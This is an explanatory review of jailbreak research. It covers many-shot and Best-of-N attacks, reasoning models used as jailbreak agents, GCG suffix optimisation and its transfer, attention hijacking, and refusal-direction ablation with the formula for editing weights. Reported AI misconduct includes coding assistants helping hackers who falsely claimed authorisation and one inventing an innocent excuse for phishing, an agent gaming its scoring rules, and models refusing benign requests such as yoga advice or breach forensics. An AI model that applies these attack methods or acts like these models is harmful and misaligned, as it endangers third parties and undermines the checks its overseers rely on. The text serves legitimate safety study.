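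Gradual attacks, which start with harmless questions and move towards the harmful one in small steps over many turns, are harder to trace to a single cause. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes their success to both causes, because following the user from turn to turn is part of being helpful and safety data contains few long conversations. That may well be right, but a developer still wouldn't know whether to change the training objective or collect more conversations.

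Xu and colleagues divide the attacks differently, into seven classes. Two of these, manipulative strategies and flaws such as poor handling of some languages, roughly match the causes in *Jailbroken*. Several others, including prompts written by another language model and random changes to a template, describe how an attacker finds a prompt. The same search method could find prompts that exploit either cause.

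### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested this mainly on Claude 2.0. Five fake exchanges had no effect on the model's answers to requests about topics such as deception and regulated goods, while 256 worked consistently. The attack became practical when developers lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The largest window grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

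The effect of adding examples followed a regular curve:

−E[log P(harmful reply | *n* examples)] = C*n*^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, and E is an average over requests. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the level it eventually approaches. This measure can detect progress even while the model almost always refuses, but it does not convert directly into an attack success rate.

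Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but they did not reduce α. If K is zero, α is 0.5 (an invented value), and safety training doubles C, an attacker can restore the original probability by using 2^(1/α), or four, times as many examples. Such training therefore makes the attack longer but doesn't prevent it, and even training on examples of the attack itself failed when the prompt was long enough. Changing the prompt before the model read it worked better. Schaeffer, a co-author, wrote that in one case this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

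Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Anil and colleagues think this is because the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. They found similar curves on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, which suggests a developer may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging in-context learning on useful tasks.

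The attacker's examples don't have to match the topic of the final question if they are varied enough. Examples about discrimination alone failed to produce deceptive content, but a varied set that left out deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions therefore doesn't need to have similar ones already.

### Asking again and again

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program randomly changes a request, for example by scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. This requires no persuasion or knowledge of the model. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried it on 159 harmful requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions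 and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, it was 50% with 100 versions, at a cost of $9, and 89% with 10,000.

Neither of the causes in *Jailbroken* explains this very well. Scrambled text may be unlike the safety training data, but the researchers found no pattern that distinguished the successful versions from the failed ones. When they sent the successful text prompts again, only about 30% of the replies were harmful. The attack seems to work mainly by producing enough variation that an unlikely reply eventually appears.

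For many models, the results fitted the curve −log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*), where ASR is the attack success rate and *N* is the number of versions. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% and 78%, correspond to *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28, using natural logarithms. With these values, the curve gives an attack success rate of about 62% at 1,000 versions.

Repeated attempts matter because small chances accumulate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63% after 100 attempts and over 99.99% after 1,000. Real success rates rise much more slowly because real attempts are not independent draws with the same probability.

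One reason is that some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of succeeding on half of a set of requests and no chance on the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries at each request would succeed on only about 43% of the set, and no number of tries would succeed on more than 50%. Each failure is evidence that the request is one of the hard ones, so it lowers the expected chance that the next try will succeed.

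Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how repeated independent tries can produce the power law that Hughes and colleagues found. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over requests, that chance follows a power law if enough requests have a tiny chance of success on each try. For the average to fall as *k*^(−*b*) after *k* tries, the density of single-try success rates *p* must behave like *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

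Tries also depend on each other when they share the same wording. Suppose that one altered version in ten works 30% of the time and the rest never work. Ten different versions, tried once each, give a 26% chance of at least one success. Ten tries of a single randomly chosen version give less than 10%, because the version is probably one that never works. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates these two kinds of repetition. If an attacker makes *N* versions and samples *M* replies to each, then

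ASR(*N*, *M*) = average over requests of {1 − [average over versions of (1 − *p*)^*M*]^*N*}

where *p* is the chance that one reply to a given version is harmful. The inner average is the chance that all *M* replies to one version fail.

Biroli also disputes the power law, arguing that its exponent slowly increases with *N*. The evidence comes from five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from adding noise to the models' input vectors instead of changing the spelling. If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will tend to underestimate how well long attacks work. Hughes and colleagues saw some of this when they used the first 1,000 text versions to predict the result at 10,000. The average error was only 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack worked best.

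Outside an experiment, earlier attempts affect later ones in other ways too. A developer may block an account after a run of suspicious requests, while a person who reads the refusals can write a better next prompt. Attackers can also combine methods. Adding many-shot examples to the altered requests cut the number of versions needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

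### Reasoning models as attackers

A language model can also do the persuading. PAIR, the automated method from 2023, sends its target one rewritten prompt at a time, without the earlier ones. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) instead let the attacking model hold a whole conversation. They gave four reasoning models a harmful goal, advice on handling refusals and a list of suggested persuasion strategies. Each attacker then talked to each of nine target models for ten turns without further human help. Across 70 goals, the attackers sent 25,200 messages. Three language models scored the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

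The headline success rate was 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 goals received a 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the chance that a single conversation succeeds. The rates for individual models, still counted over all their opponents, varied widely:

| Model | Role | Goals with a top score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87.1% |
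| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2.9% |

Qwen3 235B often failed because it revealed its strategy to the target or lost track of its role and began to defend against the jailbreak. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer for only two of the 70 goals, so the strength of the attack alone does not explain why other models of the same period were vulnerable.

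Two control experiments support the claim that the attackers' reasoning mattered. When the researchers gave the targets the harmful requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3, the target with the most top-scoring answers, produced one only 4.3% of the time. When they used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker, with the same instructions, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. The second control tested only one model without built-in reasoning, on a subset of the goals, so it can't show that all such models would fail.

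Although the attackers were described as autonomous, their strategies mostly matched the ones in their instructions. They flattered the target or built rapport in about 85% of cases and used an educational or research pretext in 69%. They did not seem able to succeed with only a brief order to jailbreak the target. A person still had to write good instructions once, but could then reuse them for every goal and target.

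### Different prompts, different internal features

If all these prompts worked by the same internal route, a developer might be able to block them together. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model they trained probes, small classifiers that use its activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attack will succeed. Some probes were linear and could only add up weighted activations, while others were small neural networks that could also respond to combinations of activations.

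On attack methods seen in training, the probes were right over 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, when guessing would give 50%. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. A probe that recognises successful role play may therefore be poor at predicting whether an encoded request will work. The two causes in *Jailbroken* do not seem to correspond to two mechanisms inside the model that are shared by different attacks, though they may still be sound descriptions of what goes wrong in training.

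Kirch and colleagues also concluded that models encode the features behind jailbreak success non-linearly. The probes' accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the best non-linear type beat the linear type by only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points on average when the researchers applied a probe trained on one layer to the others. Their interventions, which changed the models' activations in the direction that a probe associated with success or failure, are more convincing. Changes guided by non-linear probes altered the models' compliance more strongly and reliably than those guided by linear probes. Pushing towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, while pushing towards failure reduced it about as much as safety fine-tuning did.

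### What attackers type

Criminals seem to need few of these techniques. In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from people who used AI for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. The logs came from tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and the hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encodings. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied.

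Some users said they owned the target system. Others called their work a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. One user described an attack on live surveillance-camera services as a capture-the-flag contest, and the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. Another wrote in the model's persistent memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so the claim applied to every later session.

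The models sometimes objected, but often too late or only briefly. One user asked for help stress-testing a home network, and the model built a tool that can overwhelm a server with traffic. The model began to resist only after the user had the basic tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In another case, a model described a bulk email scheme as "phishing-adjacent". It withdrew the objection when the user claimed that the addresses belonged to former customers, and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. A third user met firm refusals and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

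More careful operators made sure that no single request looked harmful. A hacking framework called Hephaestus divided its campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents, each given a narrow, neutrally worded task, and Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

Neither of the two causes explains false claims of permission well. Testing a server for weaknesses is legitimate if the owner has agreed and a crime if not, and the request can be identical in both cases. The model cannot check from the conversation whether the owner agreed, and more safety examples would not change that. Models can ask for proof, and in some of the logs they did. One refused to run an exploit on a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations with the same user, a short statement such as "my own server" was enough.

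The logs cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because they come only from people careless enough to expose them and Cisco Talos did not count how many requests the models refused. Some of the users appeared to be honest researchers, and a stricter model would have hindered them. Talos reports that in July 2026 the main cloud model used by the AI company Hugging Face refused to analyse forensic data while the company was dealing with a breach, which delayed the company's response.

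## How does optimisation with gradients find a jailbreak?

People who write jailbreaks by hand have to guess which wording will work. Someone with the model's weights can use a program to measure how each change to a prompt affects the chance of a compliant reply, and keep the changes that help. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix to put after the request.

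### The loss and the search

The search needs a number to minimise. The attacker chooses a target opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and defines the loss as

L(*x*) = −log P(*t* | *x*)

Here *x* is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and *t* is the target opening. P(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the model begins its reply with *t*. It is the product of the probabilities of each token in *t*, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is zero when this probability is 1.

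The target covers only the opening of the answer because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, since many different answers would serve the attacker and each would fit only one request. The target also restates the request because, if it were just "Sure", the search might find a suffix with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke.

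Text is hard to optimise because it is discrete. Gradient descent makes many tiny adjustments, but there is nothing between one token and another. A program can instead adjust the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively trivial to construct. But the resulting vectors typically don't match any real tokens, so they can't be entered in a chat window, which accepts only text. Trying every suffix is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 suffixes of ten tokens. Even testing every way to change one of those ten tokens would take about 320,000 runs of the model.

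GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token in the suffix. It represents each of these tokens as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for all the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list gives a number *g* for each possible token. Replacing token *a* with token *b* should change the loss by roughly *g*(*b*) − *g*(*a*), so the most promising replacements are the tokens with the lowest values of *g*.

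These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore picks a random sample of swaps from the shortlists for all positions, runs the model on each resulting prompt and computes the actual loss. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process on the new prompt.

In an example with invented numbers, the target opening has a probability of 0.10, so the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. The program uses the gradient to choose three swaps, then tests them.

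| Prompt | Real loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| Swap A | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Swap B | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Swap C | 2.5 | 0.08 |

GCG keeps swap B, which doubles the probability of the target. Swap C looked promising on the gradient's estimate but actually lowered that probability, which is why the real evaluation is necessary.

An earlier method called AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, except that it chooses one position at each step and tests replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG made the open-weight chat model Vicuna produce an exact harmful string 88% of the time, while AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time.

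To make a suffix universal, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests and looks for swaps that lower the total. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The total can also include losses from several models, which makes the suffix more likely to work on models that weren't included.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

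Zou and colleagues tested GCG directly on two open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suffix for each request | 99% | 56% |
| One suffix for 25 requests, tested on the same 25 | 100% | 88% |
| The same suffix, tested on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

They then optimised suffixes on versions of Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, added them to 388 new requests, and sent these to closed models. In the last row of the next table, a request counts as a success if at least one of four suffixes worked.

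| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With one suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| With any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The scoring behind these results was lenient, so they may overstate how easily suffixes can be used to attack any model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which followed the same scoring method, checked only for stock refusal phrases. For PaLM 2, the scoring also allowed eight replies to each prompt. Zou and colleagues told the developers about the attack before publishing it and expected their examples to stop working.

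### Transfer to other and newer models

Later tests showed that transfer depends heavily on the target model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, optimised suffixes on the same sets of models as Zou and colleagues and tried them on 13 open-weight models. The suffixes worked on some, but had almost no effect on the six models with preference training, which came from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in either direction. Even suffixes optimised directly on the 13-billion version raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

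Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original scoring and got similar results for the models that both studies had tested. They conclude that the two studies' results differ because theirs covered a wider range of models.

The evidence on closed models is mixed. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improves on GCG's search and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix optimised on a small Vicuna model, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. *SlotGCG* (2026) also chooses where in the prompt to insert the tokens. Using the same Vicuna model, it reports success rates that match or exceed those of the original GCG suffixes on targets including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in how the two papers chose tokens and positions, and in how they judged replies, may explain part of the gap between their results.

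Using more varied source models improves transfer somewhat. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) raised its transfer rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0% by adding source models that split text into different tokens. Its search uses no gradients, yet it succeeded on 90.2% of requests when applied directly to Llama 2, compared with 43.9% for GCG. Gradients are therefore not always the best way to choose promising swaps.

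GPT-5 was a much harder target. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hid instructions in the emails and other data that AI agents read, and used GCG to find text that would make the agents follow them. Text optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5. These prompt injections had to make the agent carry out a specific action, which is more demanding than getting it to produce a harmful reply.

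*SALSA* (2026) is the strongest recent evidence that suffixes can still transfer widely. Its method learns from a collection of successful suffixes and generates new ones like them, rather than searching for each one separately. It succeeded on every request against three newer open-weight models, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, although the original suffixes came from smaller models in other families. This makes it unlikely that suffixes exploit only the quirks of one model.

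Closed systems also complicate the comparison because their developers may have patched known attacks or put filters around the model. A failed transfer therefore does not prove that the model itself would have refused.

### AI agents that write the search algorithm

AI agents can now improve the search algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms, their past results and a program that scored new algorithms using a fixed amount of computation. An agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, mostly without human help.

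One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that developers use as a filter. The algorithms searched for a suffix that would make it label a harmful message as safe. Each algorithm optimised its suffix on one message, and the researchers then tested that suffix on 40 other messages about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of them, and the best algorithm written by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 80%.

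The agent's algorithm outperformed the published one because its suffix generalised better. The published algorithm reached a lower loss on the message used for the search (0.02 against 0.13) but a higher loss on the new messages (0.91 against 0.23).

In a second experiment, the agents developed algorithms for making three small models output random sequences of tokens, a task that involves no harmful content. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best ones succeeded every time, while the best earlier algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after tuning. Only the algorithms carried over to the new model, not the suffixes, because each search still used the target model's own gradients.

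The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and access to the internet, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. In one run, it stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. This lowered the training loss but did not help on new messages. *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

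### Why the strings work

Minimising the loss produces a suffix of odd tokens that makes the model more likely to open its reply compliantly. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced this effect to attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The suffix works mainly by dominating the model's computation at the special tokens that mark the start of its reply.

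They took 1,000 successful attacks on Google's small Gemma 2 model and blocked attention from the suffix to these special tokens. Nearly all the attacks then failed, whereas only some failed when they blocked attention from the suffix to other parts of the text. In the reverse test, they copied the attention outputs at the special tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. This made most of the failed attacks succeed.

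The suffix does more than produce the opening words. When the researchers prefilled an affirmative opening and then blocked the same attention, most of the attacks still failed.

Successful suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output at the last special token as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request's contribution almost disappeared in some layers. Presumably the model can still answer the request because the reply's tokens can attend to it directly.

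This dominance also helps explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. The correlation between a suffix's dominance and its universality was 0.55, so dominance matters but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

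Experiments that alter attention suggest that it helps cause the jailbreaks. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the suffix raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. Weakening the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the special tokens cut the success rate of existing attacks on Gemma 2 from 60% to 9%, and lowered its scores on general tests by about 1 to 2 percentage points. New attacks optimised against this defence might succeed more often, and most of the analysis covers one small model.

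### Why they transfer

A suffix can transfer from one request to another or from one model to another. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of transfer, using 10,000 suffixes for each of four open-weight models. Suffixes that pushed the activations further from the refusal direction were more likely to work on new requests. How similar the requests were in meaning mattered little, so a suffix made for a fraud request has only a slightly better chance of working on another fraud request than on one about malware. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

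Too much optimisation can reduce transfer. Zou and colleagues saw success on closed models rise during the first half of a search and then fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern in transfer between requests, where suffixes that still had a high loss worked on 71.3% of other requests and those with a low loss worked on 46.3%. This suggests that heavily optimised suffixes fit one prompt too closely, although the paper compared only 15 suffixes.

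Zou and colleagues suspected that suffixes transfer better between similar models. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which might be why suffixes optimised on it worked so well on GPT-3.5. The researchers proposed testing this idea by training imitations of other closed models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did much the same with open-weight models. They first compared 20 models in pairs, checking whether both models' activations placed the same harmless prompts close together. Jailbreak transfer was never weak between models with very similar activations, though it was also strong between some dissimilar models. They then trained three models to imitate models from other families, using those models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. GCG suffixes made on the imitations transferred better than suffixes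 made on the same models before this training.

This is good evidence that similarity causes some of the transfer. It also means an attacker can benefit from a closed model's answers to harmless questions, even if the model refuses every harmful one.

How well a suffix transfers must depend on the target model's robustness as well as its similarity to the source model. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred much more easily from Llama 3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, to the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than in the opposite direction. Similarity alone cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

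### The comparison with images

Adversarial suffixes resemble an older problem in image recognition. Researchers had known for about a decade that tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier give the wrong label, even when a person sees no difference. These adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers too. Zou and colleagues discuss the theory that classifiers rely on patterns that predict labels well but break under small changes. Models trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns and so share weaknesses. Language models trained on similar text could share weaknesses for the same reason.

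Attacks on text can be conspicuous, unlike attacks on image classifiers. A large change to a picture might alter what it shows, so the classifier's new label could be correct. Giving someone instructions for a bomb is wrong whatever suffix the prompt has, so the attacker can add any text that works.

A model that accepts both text and images is easier to jailbreak through images. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so a program can follow the gradient in small steps without choosing among tokens. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) optimised images that made four open models begin their replies with chosen toxic phrases in every test. The best text attack they tried succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna.

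That low rate could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the attack was weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test problems on the older model GPT-2, using brute force to ensure each had a solution. The better of the two text attacks they tested solved 11% of the problems, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The attack missed solutions that existed, so its failure on Vicuna was poor evidence of safety. The researchers conjectured that a better search would also break text-only models, and GCG appeared a month later.

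### Strings that read like ordinary text

GCG's suffixes are often gibberish, to which a language model gives a low probability. A program could stop many plain GCG suffixes by rejecting any message whose probability under a small model is too low, but an attacker can search for readable text instead.

AutoDAN starts with readable jailbreak prompts and rewrites their sentences and paragraphs. It ranks the new versions by how likely they are to produce a harmful reply, keeps the best and repeats. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) shows one AutoDAN prompt that worked on both Llama 3 70B and OPT-125m, a model with several hundred times fewer parameters.

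Readable attacks can also be more effective. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, the black-box method from 2023. TAP's messages looked like urgent orders from an administrator and succeeded 45.2% of the time on agents that used Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG.

Readable prompts do not transfer any more reliably. Meade and colleagues found that AutoDAN's prompts also transferred unevenly and did particularly badly on preference-trained models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which evolves simulated conversations, reports that attacks developed on stronger models often work on smaller ones, but attacks from weaker models do not necessarily work on larger ones. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tested several earlier attacks on GPT-5, including TAP and PAIR, and all scored 0%. Its own strongest attack, which keeps the prompt's meaning coherent during the search,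 reached 18.67%.

An attacker who knows about a detector can also optimise against it. Zou and colleagues point out that detectors for adversarial images had consistently failed because attackers could search for inputs that fooled both the detector and the classifier.

### What white-box tests are good for

A white-box test realistically simulates an attack on an open-weight model, because every attacker has the weights. For closed models, it measures what could happen in a bad case. Carlini and colleagues compare this to testing a self-driving car in the worst conditions an adversary could create, even if nobody is expected to try to crash it. A successful attack proves that a dangerous input exists, and a black-box attacker might find it or a similar one by other means.

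These tests are particularly useful for judging defences. A defence that blocks a fixed list of old suffixes may fail as soon as someone runs a new search against it, and a developer with the weights can run that search before release. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attack algorithms written by AI agents. White-box access also lets researchers trace how an attack works, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with attention.

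A failed white-box attack is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a solution, as it did in the GPT-2 tests, and a person or another language model may succeed with an approach outside the search. On Qwen3-4B, TAP did better than GCG even though TAP used only the model's replies and GCG used the weights. So developers also need to test closed models with strong black-box attacks.

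## Why does removing one direction from a model's activations stop it refusing?

Adversarial suffixes tend to work better the further they push a model's activations away from the refusal direction. Someone who has the weights can delete the direction itself instead of using a suffix. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that deleting it makes chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse and leaves most of their other abilities intact. Practitioners call the technique abliteration. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that edited versions now appear within days of almost every popular open-weight release.

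### Finding and deleting the direction

As a transformer processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The list starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer uses it to compute an update, which is added back to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The list usually has thousands of entries, so we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Features of the text, such as its sentiment or language, often correspond to directions in this space.

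Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction by running each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes one request from another, so the difference mostly reflects what the harmful requests have in common. They calculated this difference at different layers and at different tokens between the request and the reply, which gave them many candidate directions. They kept the one that best controlled refusal with few side effects.

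Let *r* be this direction, scaled to have length 1. Removing it from an activation *x* means subtracting the part of *x* that lies along *r*:

x′ = x − (r · x)r

The dot product r · x measures how far *x* extends along *r*. In two dimensions, if x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) from *x* leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of x′ and *r* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along *r*. The subtraction doesn't change the part of *x* at right angles to *r*. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, it leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, which helps explain why it does so little damage.

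### What the model does without it

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". These results show that refusal depends on the direction and that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal.

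The next table gives attack success rates on a separate set of 159 harmful requests.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains safety guidelines, and with the prompt in place the model still refused most requests after the direction was removed. The prompt offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave it out.

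Removing the direction did little harm to the models' other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues did not find this drop surprising, because the test's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

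These results suggest that some layers detect requests the model should refuse and pass a signal to later layers, which write the reply. Most of that signal seems to travel along one direction that nearly all harmful requests share. Without that direction, the later layers would lose most of the signal and handle the request like any other. This fits the small diversion of unsafe inputs that Jain and colleagues described.

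Adversarial suffixes also weaken the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues added one successful suffix to 128 harmful requests and ran them through Qwen 1.8B. The direction became about as weak as it is for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it strong. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues later found a similar shift in Gemma 2. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model, but a larger study by Ball and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

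### Why the edit can be permanent

Deleting the direction while the model runs requires special software, but an attacker can get the same result by changing the weights once. The residual stream is the sum of the token's starting representation and everything the layers add to it, so if the changed weights give none of these terms a component along *r*, the sum has none either.

Suppose a layer adds W*a* to the stream, where W is a weight matrix and *a* is the layer's internal result. Replacing W with W′ = W − r(rᵀW) changes the addition to

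W′a = Wa − r(r · Wa)

This is the earlier projection, applied to W*a*. Because it holds for every *a*, the output of the new weights never has a component along *r*, whatever the prompt. The result is an ordinary model file that runs at normal speed and that anyone can copy. Unlike the fine-tuning attacks, the edit needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5.

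### One direction or several?

The 2024 experiments show that a single direction is enough to control refusal, but not whether it is the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for a direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added, and that makes it answer harmful requests when removed without changing its answers to harmless ones. Removing the directions they found did less damage than removing the difference of averages, which lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3. Removing the new direction lowered it only to 67.9.

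They then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. The regions have the form of a cone, which contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the *b*s are directions at right angles to each other and the λs are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. In a two-dimensional cone, b₁ and b₂ each control refusal and so does every direction between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, although larger Qwen models coped better with this than smaller ones.

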